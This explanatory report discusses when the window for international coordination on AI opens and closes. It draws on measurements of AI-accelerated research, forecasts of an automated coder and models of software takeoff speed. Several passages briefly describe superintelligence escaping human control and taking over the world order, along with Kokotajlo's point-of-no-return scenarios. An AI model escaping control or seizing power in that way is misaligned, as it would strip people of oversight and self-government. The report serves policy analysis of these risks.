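# How Long the Window for Coordination Lasts Before a Decisive AI Advantage

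## What the coordination window is and what marks its two ends

The coordination window is the period that opens when agreement among rivals in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) becomes urgent and closes when agreement can no longer change the outcome. The rivals are states, chiefly the United States and China, and the companies that build the most capable systems. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If they come to do most of it, AI could pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less time than governments usually need to negotiate a treaty. Whoever is ahead then may see no reason to bargain.

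An advocate of a worldwide ban on superintelligence wrote in the online magazine Persuasion that the window to act is narrow and closing. Measuring the window's length requires an opening date and a closing date, and people who agree on almost everything else can choose different dates.

No study measures the interval directly, so researchers infer it from models they built for other purposes. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled how feedback can widen an early economic lead instead of eroding it, and concluded that the time for action may be shorter than ordinary policy cycles. The model covers economic rivalry under the idealised assumptions that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it.

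Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, came closer to modelling the window itself. In the model, two countries halt work on more capable AI but continue safety research, while their stocks of AI chips keep growing. The later in the pause the weaker country cheats, the more chips it has and the sooner it can catch up. Deterring cheating therefore takes more monitoring as the pause goes on, and at some date the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause. In the main example, that date is month 18.9.

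Gan also ran the model with much higher risks, under which an unrestrained race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The pause then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race looks so deadly that the leader would not restart its own programme even after catching the other side cheating, so threatening to restart would not deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the danger of a race enough to make the threat believable. Gan chose the inputs for illustration and does not present the dates as estimates of how long a treaty would last. Gan also counts the months from the start of the pause, after the two countries have agreed, so the dates bear only indirectly on how long rivals have to reach an agreement.

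### Basic terms

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) allows for both a slow transition to superintelligence, which would give states and societies time to adapt, and a much faster one, in which AI systems improve AI systems in a self-reinforcing cycle.

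A lead is how far the front-runner is ahead, measured in calendar time or in capability. The two measures don't always change together. If both sides halt, the capability gap stays the same, but the time since the leader was at the follower's level keeps growing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has such an advantage when its technology and other means are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to the definition as Mateusz quotes it in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. The standard depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy.

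Lock-in is a state of affairs that later actors cannot reverse. It could result from one state dominating the world or from a set of arrangements that nobody planned.

Coordination covers anything from a hotline between two capitals to a treaty with inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is at the demanding end. Under its draft terms, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a similarly ambitious US–China deal called Plan A. In Gan's summary, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited facilities. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects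 the daily business to look less formal. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he described hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, and compared them with the American and Soviet staffs who planned together during the Second World War without trusting each other.

How much of the window is usable depends on the form of coordination. Two governments can set up a hotline quickly, but new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, so a window long enough for a hotline may be too short for inspections. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) doubted that superintelligence would necessarily speed up these negotiations by much.

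### When the window opens

The earliest candidate for the start of the window is the date when AI measurably speeds up AI research. Researchers express this effect as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research advances with AI help than without it. If a treaty takes years, negotiators need the first reliable sign, which is the reason for starting the window here. But the multiplier has no natural threshold. Better software tools have always helped programmers, so someone has to decide whether a multiplier of 1.1 or 2 counts as urgent. Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of the self-reinforcing cycle are arguably already visible in the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering. If so, the window is already open under this definition.

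Other analysts start the window at the automated coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI developer. Gan begins the takeoff period there and ends it at an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, 18 months later if nobody slows down. The automated coder is a more clearly defined milestone than a multiplier, but it comes late, and a company might reach it well before any government hears of it. Progress after it may also be uneven. In Gan's calibration, the first half of the progress takes about 15 of the 18 months and the second half about 3, so most of the time passes while the systems still look manageable.

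The window could also be said to open politically, when rival governments both recognise the danger. Agreement becomes possible at that point, though it may have become urgent long before. The date is still a plausible opening because time in which neither side would negotiate is of little use for reaching an agreement. Recognition may not be enough, however. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing, depending on the capability gap between them and the risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, both can acknowledge that a race will probably end in ruin and still race, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more. Under other conditions, both prefer a shared pause to a shared race, and the obstacle is trust, because each worries that it will pause alone.

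### When the window closes

The arrival of superintelligence is a convenient closing point because it is the event forecasters most often date. It could also leave an agreement between two governments with little to govern, since Rendall and colleagues warned that a superintelligence could escape human control and end up at the top of the international order. But they also noted that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements and let countries make binding commitments. If people kept control of a superintelligence, its arrival could leave room for a bargain, or even make one easier.

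Another closing date is the day a single actor becomes able to dominate, in Bostrom's sense. From that day the leader can refuse any terms it dislikes, even if it never uses its power. Sources disagree about how soon that day would follow superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called it plausible in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a lead of mere months could be decisive if takeoff is rapid (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that very advanced AI may give a decisive advantage over rivals who have today's systems but none over rivals who are only slightly behind. Mateusz objected that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted there, so being much more powerful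 falls well short of domination. If the sceptics are right, this closing date is far off or never comes.

The chance to change the outcome can also disappear while nobody dominates anything. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, called this the point of no return, and meant by it the day on which people who try to make AI less dangerous can no longer make much difference. The post was about career planning. People were asking how long they had before AI took over, and Kokotajlo answered that they had the wrong date in mind, since their work could become useless years earlier. Kokotajlo gave three examples:

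- A superhuman AI agent exists but is still confined. Nobody knows how to give it safe goals, other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to persuade them not to. Conquest of the world might take years more, but the result is settled.
- Weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve faster than the methods for controlling them, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown.
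- AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government or company will take the risks seriously.

Kokotajlo cited in support the philosopher Toby Ord, who had argued that planners should focus on when they can still act, not on when the disaster occurs. Kokotajlo added that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun, in which case the window would have no single closing date. His definition also concerns one group, the people who work to reduce AI risk. Applied to diplomacy, it becomes the date after which no agreement the rivals could actually reach would make much difference. This is the widest of the closing tests because any kind of lock-in satisfies it, including irreversible steps after which several powers remain.

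An agreement to slow AI development can change when the window closes. In a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. An estimate of the window's length therefore applies to a future in which nobody has yet agreed to slow down.

### One invented future, nine windows

The effect of these choices is easiest to see in a single fixed sequence of events. The dates in the sequence below are invented and are not forecasts.

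- January 2027: measurements show that AI help has made AI research advance one and a half times as fast.
- January 2030: a leading company has an automated coder.
- October 2030: after a serious accident, the American and Chinese governments both accept that the danger is real.
- April 2031: both countries' economies and armed forces depend on AI so heavily that neither government could carry out a halt. Neither dominates the other.
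- July 2031: superintelligence exists in one country, and a slightly weaker system in the other.
- January 2036: one country could disable the other's forces and impose its will on the world.

| Opening | Closing: point of no return (April 2031) | Closing: superintelligence (July 2031) | Closing: one actor could dominate (January 2036) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI measurably speeds AI research (January 2027) | 4 years 3 months | 4 years 6 months | 9 years |
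| Automated coder (January 2030) | 1 year 3 months | 1 year 6 months | 6 years |
| Both governments recognise the danger (October 2030) | 6 months | 9 months | 5 years 3 months |

Two analysts could agree on every event and still report windows of six months and nine years. If the accident had happened in June 2031 but every technical milestone had kept its date, the two governments would have recognised the danger two months after the point of no return, and by those two tests there would have been no window.

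### States, companies or both

The dates also depend on who has to agree. Companies see their own progress before governments do, so the window may open earlier for them. But an agreement among one country's companies is still vulnerable to rivals abroad. Gan calculated what share of computing power a country's developers should jointly devote to more capable AI if they had no foreign competitor. The answer was 0.06 percent, compared with 50 percent at full speed, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe from their own systems. If a foreign rival were racing, the same restraint would let it overtake them after about 13.6 months. These figures rest on assumed inputs, but companies that cooperated perfectly at home could still face a deadline from abroad even if the exact numbers were different.

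The window between states may also stay open after competition between companies ends, because a company that outruns every competitor may still be subject to its own government. In a comment under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano judged that an economically dominant firm would more likely have its assets confiscated by force than get away with seizing the world's resources. He made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump in capability, which could leave a government no time to react. Grace, in the same discussion, wrote that the United States might have dominated the world with the atomic bomb in 1945, but that any small group within the project would have found that hard. Without a sudden jump in capability, a state could probably reach a dominant position before a company could.

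Plan A involves both levels. As Kokotajlo described it to Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies and every party could check what the others were doing, without a global regulator. He now favours regulating in the United States first and then inviting China to match it, partly because he thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American progress would slow China's too. The United States could start without waiting for China to share its view of the danger.

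## Signs and forecasts that date the start of the window

If the window opens when AI measurably speeds up AI research, it has probably opened already, at least at one company. No company claims to have an automated coder yet. Of two forecasters who have studied the question closely, one expects it around 2028 and the other around 2030. The American and Chinese governments have not both accepted that there is a danger to bargain over.

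### Measurements of AI at work on AI

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began publishing an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL4, where Anthropic says that AI "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August, and did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records, so the result depends partly on ratings by the systems being assessed. The index also doesn't measure the speed of research, which doesn't necessarily increase when AI does more of the work.

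OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set and defined this goal itself, and also measured the results. By mid-August, its agents, AI systems that work through multi-step tasks, put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its human researchers. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than counts of agent workdays suggest, because the work that AI can't do becomes the bottleneck.

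Working hours are a particularly loose measure. Anthropic's agents have logged more hours than its staff since March 2026, but they spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

Evidence from the summer about the pace of research was more modest. Anthropic reported in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company still found no sustained doubling in September, when it published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that accompanies a model). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The original authors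 rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but the agents managed all the engineering, so they probably fell short in the research itself.

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that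 faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The headline number is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. A true figure of 1.7 would fit both METR's estimate and the system card.

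METR's figure compares Anthropic's pace now with its earlier pace rather than with its pace without AI, so it isn't quite a progress multiplier either. Lorica gives METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, a doubling means that without AI Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace, and the multiplier is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 at the high end. These multipliers ignore any help AI gave before October 2025. An analyst who treats a multiplier of 1.1 as urgent would conclude that the window is open at Anthropic, while one who waits for 2 would probably conclude that it isn't open yet.

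Staff estimates and code counts suggest larger gains but deserve less weight. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used code counts instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line was as good as before, output per researcher more than doubled in all of Kwa's models. Kwa presented this as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree.

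### Forecasts of the automated coder

In the same May review, METR faulted Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. This is a reason not to wait for the automated coder before saying the window has opened. Anyone who does use that milestone as the start still has to rely on forecasts for its date.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast the milestone for the AI Futures Project, partly with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Thomas Kwa built a simpler model for METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note of February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters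 Update Their AI Timelines*. Their median dates are for different events:

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (April 2026) | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland (April 2026) | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Kwa, METR (February 2026) | AI that does 99 percent of AI R&D | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
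| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

A median doesn't show how unsure a forecaster is. In December 2025, Lifland's median was mid-2032, but he put a 10 percent chance on a date before mid-2027 and another 10 percent on a date after 2085.

METR's assessment prompted some earlier dates. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation index to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly near-full automation by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) But the index covers only half a year of work, all of it with people involved, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, and the system it describes would still work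 under human supervision.

### How METR's research note arrives at 2032

The AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and Kwa found that changing one of them could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's own model has eight. In it, people and computing power improve AI software, better software lets AI take over more research tasks, and people then concentrate on the tasks that remain:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

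S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it improves. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has taken over. If f is one half, the same people cover half as many tasks and finish them twice as fast, and if f is 99 percent, they finish them a hundred times as fast. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

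The automated share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute (C times S) grows. Under Kwa's assumptions about the curve, going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute, and going from 50 to 99 percent takes about 1,000 to 240 million times as much. Kwa assumed that in early 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, or 13-fold combined. At that constant rate, going from 50 to 99 percent would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. In the full model, automation also speeds up research, and growth in computing power slows from about 2029.

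Several of Kwa's choices push the date later. In the model, AI never automates all of the work, and progress on one task can't make up for a shortfall on another. Kwa also left out any separate effect of superhuman research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments. But the inputs are "basically educated guesses", the whole exercise took about 15 hours, and Kwa doubts that anyone could test the model on earlier years, when AI automated very little. Unless progress stalls or governments deliberately slow it, Kwa thinks the date would fall after 2036 only if automation were slow and returns also diminished steeply.

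The equation also helps reconcile the 2026 measurements. Kwa's ranges imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so doubling researchers' effective labour speeds up research by only 7 to 27 percent. Even the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would make research 1.3 to 2.4 times as fast, close to METR's range for the company.

### Why the expert panel's date is so much later

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition accounts for part of the gap. It requires AI to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one is enough to delay the date. Definitions can move forecasts by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it.

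Forecasters also really disagree about timing. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years. Someone who agrees and expects the automated coder in 2030 would find it hard to also expect professionals to stay ahead of AI until 2050. The panel's median expert presumably expects either a later automated coder or much slower progress from coding to everything else. If progress is that slow, the window could be open today and last another two decades.

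### Recognition by governments

By the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace, while the American president denied that there was a problem. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown and government regulation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the slowdown, according to The Indian Express, but Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that President Donald Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Washington and Beijing agreed later that month to hold talks on AI, but they can talk without sharing a view of the risk. The window has not yet opened if it requires both governments to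 recognise the danger.

Even observers with unusual access can be late to judge whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, but was published on 5 November, almost four months later. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had also seen a private version of Anthropic's report, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

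Foreign governments have less evidence, because companies keep their strongest models private for a time. As thezvi noted, someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models undermine that reading. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. So the evidence most likely to persuade a rival government to negotiate could also help its companies develop AI faster.

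Delay does more harm as research speeds up. Suppose the window would close in six years at the old pace of progress, and governments need two years to negotiate. They then have four years to decide. If research runs twice as fast, the window closes in three years and they have only one year to decide. Eighteen months of indecision, harmless at the old pace, would then leave them six months short.

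Governments could save some of that time by settling their response before the evidence arrives. IFP, an American think tank, proposes identifying in advance which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, it would have incentives to shift resources towards spreading existing AI capabilities or making further automation safer. Rivals could accept such a rule while still disagreeing about how near the danger is, but they would need a measurement they both trust. That may be hard to get, since METR questioned whether Anthropic had correctly applied even its own threshold.

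## Models in which AI-driven software research makes takeoff fast

Once a company has an automated coder, the time left before superintelligence depends largely on whether AI research keeps getting faster as AI takes over more of it. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated a 30 percent chance of superintelligence within one year of that point and a 60 percent chance within three years. Using a different model, Tom Davidson and Houlden concluded that AI improving its own software would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, but probably not more than ten. On these estimates, rivals who start bargaining when the automated coder arrives could easily run out of time to agree on a treaty. However, the models depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured.

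### Why progress could speed up or fizzle out

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own software, and AI progress accelerates even without more chips. Software here includes training methods, data and the tools around a model. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the idea with a toy model. One AI researcher, running on a fixed stock of chips, writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to halve the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, so after two months the same chips can run two.

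The next improvement is harder to find. Suppose it takes six papers, which two researchers finish in three months, and the one after that takes 18, which four researchers finish in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the next improvement takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, the doublings become so short that efficiency in the toy model goes to infinity after eight months.

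Eth and Davidson measure the returns to software research with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. At exactly 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much work as the last. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to what better software, better chips and more spending now achieve together.

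Epoch AI estimated r from human research by comparing efficiency gains in image recognition with growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gave 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for how efficiently AI learns from trial and error. Most of Epoch's central estimates are above 1, but they don't rule out a fizzle. The image recognition figure is based on the compute needed to train a system, while the toy model depends on the compute needed to run one.

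### The three stages of the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model covers both the period before the automated coder and the takeoff after it. Its inputs include how fast a leading company's computing power and staff grow, how fast ideas become harder to find, and how fast AI improves at coding and research taste. The forecasters give each uncertain input a range, run many simulations with values drawn from those ranges, and record when each simulation reaches a series of milestones.

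The first stage ends with the automated coder, an AI that would let a company do without its human coders. In the December version, the forecasters adjusted METR's trend in coding-task length for changes in computing power, staff and AI help. They also guessed how long a task AI must be able to handle to reach that point. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether month-long tasks would be enough or whether AI would have to handle tasks that take a hundred years.

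In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to date the milestone, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI now makes engineers twice as fast, that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The three methods give similar dates. The forecasters find this encouraging, but they chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views.

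Stage two runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that can do all AI research and makes human researchers unnecessary to it. With an automated coder, a company can carry out experiments faster, but it still needs people to decide which ones are worth running. How long this stage lasts depends on:

- how much faster coding speeds up research as a whole, given that experiments also need computing power
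- how good the AI's research taste already is when the automated coder arrives
- how quickly that taste improves.

In stage three, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The model defines superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. In some runs, progress from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes months. In others, the acceleration fades, and reaching superintelligence requires more chips. The forecasters say their conversion from skill at AI research to general ability is very rough.

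Many of the inputs that decide the speed of takeoff don't come from data, unlike METR's trend and the recent growth in computing power. The most important is how quickly research taste improves. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that essentially nobody had studied this publicly. The forecasters inferred it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. They also had to estimate how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median researcher does, which Lifland put at 3.7 times.

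Preliminary results from P-Zero Research have since suggested that Claude Opus 5 performs about as well as human experts on research-taste tasks that have checkable answers. In response, Lifland raised by about a tenth his estimate of how quickly taste improves, according to the AI Futures Project's August update. Kokotajlo's estimate was already about 30 percent higher than Lifland's new one. The results may not carry over to long research programmes, where it can take years to find out whether a direction was a good one.

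### How a small change in one ratio turns months into years

The forecasters sum up much of stage three in a ratio called b, which is the time one doubling of the progress multiplier takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last. They calculate b for the period after AI has taken over all research, and count only improvements in research taste.

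Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings would make the progress multiplier about a thousand times as large, and the time they take depends on b:

| b | First two doublings | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 months | 1 week | 19 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 13 months | 2 years 7 months | 13 years |

The fastest and slowest cases are only three months apart after two doublings, but more than 11 years apart after ten. A government that waited to see which case it was in could find out too late to negotiate. The 13 years are not a forecast, though, because the example leaves out growth in computing power, which the full model includes, and superintelligence might take more or fewer than ten doublings.

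With Lifland's inputs, the median b was about 1.2, so better taste alone would not make progress accelerate in the typical run. It was below 1 in 38 percent of runs and below 0.7 in 17 percent. More chips and better coding also speed up takeoff in all of these runs. According to the AI Futures Project, 26 percent of runs went from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43 percent did so in less than three years.

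Lifland then used his own judgement to raise these figures to 30 and 60 percent. He added 17 percentage points to the second figure, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and manufactures chips, and automation of the wider economy. He thought these would take longer to have an effect than software research, but could still bring superintelligence within three years in many of the slower runs. Kokotajlo also shifted his forecast towards faster takeoff, though he said he trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date of the automated coder.

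In the AXRP interview, recorded earlier in 2026 and published in August, Lifland gave a median of about two years from automated coder to superintelligence. He put the 80th percentile at ten years or perhaps a bit more, which implies roughly a one in five chance that this part of the window lasts a decade or more.

He also explained why subtracting one of his median dates from the other overstates the window between them. His median dates for the automated coder and for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The wait for the automated coder and the time from then until expert-level AI each have a small chance of being very long, and a long delay in either one postpones the later date.

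In its August update, the AI Futures Project forecast a somewhat slower takeoff because its model now includes the time it takes to train each new AI. The forecasts also now assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster on the project, worried that because the model had previously omitted training time, it might lack other delays too. In his own forecast of the time from automated coder to AI that matches top experts, he set a minimum of six months for a quarter of the runs. He also capped many runs at ten, five or two years to allow for AI that speeds up chip production.

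### The faster forecast behind AI 2027

The same group had earlier published a faster forecast alongside *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives about a year after AI automates coding. The group divided takeoff into milestones for this forecast and estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each one to the next without AI help. It then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at each milestone and simulated how much calendar time takeoff would take.

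That model held computing power fixed and had a b of about 0.7. The AI Futures Project explained in December that most of the change to 1.2 comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. Even so, the newer model gives a 38 percent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old forecast's median. The share of runs with b below 1 is also 38 percent, but only by coincidence. The newer model also produces fewer extremely slow takeoffs, because growing computing power sustains progress when software improvements become scarce.

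In the new model, earlier takeoffs tend to be faster. Among runs in which AI masters coding in 2027, 35 percent have a b below that of the *AI 2027* model, about twice the share among all runs. If this is right, a window that opens sooner will probably also be shorter. That possibility matters more since Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, as the AI Futures Project reported in its first update of 2026. Kokotajlo wasn't convinced by the pattern, though, because he suspected that a late takeoff might be extremely fast, since companies would have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then.

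The record of *AI 2027* so far provides little evidence about takeoff speed. The AI Futures Project calculated in August 2026 that real progress was running at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. But that comparison covers only progress toward the automated coder, and nobody can yet test the scenario's predictions for the year after that. Its political predictions have been less accurate. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2026 China would be merging its AI projects and giving them high priority, but the forecasters have seen no sign of this.

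### Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) simulates what happens after AI takes over all AI research. The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. It assumes that computing power then stays constant and that nobody pauses for safety checks or legal review.

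The time that software takes to double changes with each doubling:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r has the same meaning as in the toy model. The other exponent, p, describes how much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel. At its median of 0.3, twice as many researchers make progress only 23 percent faster. Each time software doubles, r also falls by a fixed amount, and it reaches zero when software can't improve any further. The simulation draws its inputs from these ranges:

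| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel research (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up rests mostly on opinion. Five AI researchers estimated how much such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5, which is equivalent to about 10 times for software alone. Their separate estimates for each source of gain implied 28 times, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy gains.

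Forethought's calculation of r starts from Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson and Houlden doubled it to 2.8 because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, then raised it to 4 for gains from fine-tuning and similar work after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get bigger machines on which to find easy improvements. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse before AI takes over the research. Without the doubling, and if the other adjustments stayed proportional, the median would be about 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow from the start.

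At the median values, r falls from 1.2 to 1 once software has improved roughly 70-fold, which is a sixth of the way to its limits on a logarithmic scale. Progress accelerates until then and slows afterwards, though it may remain much faster than today for some time.

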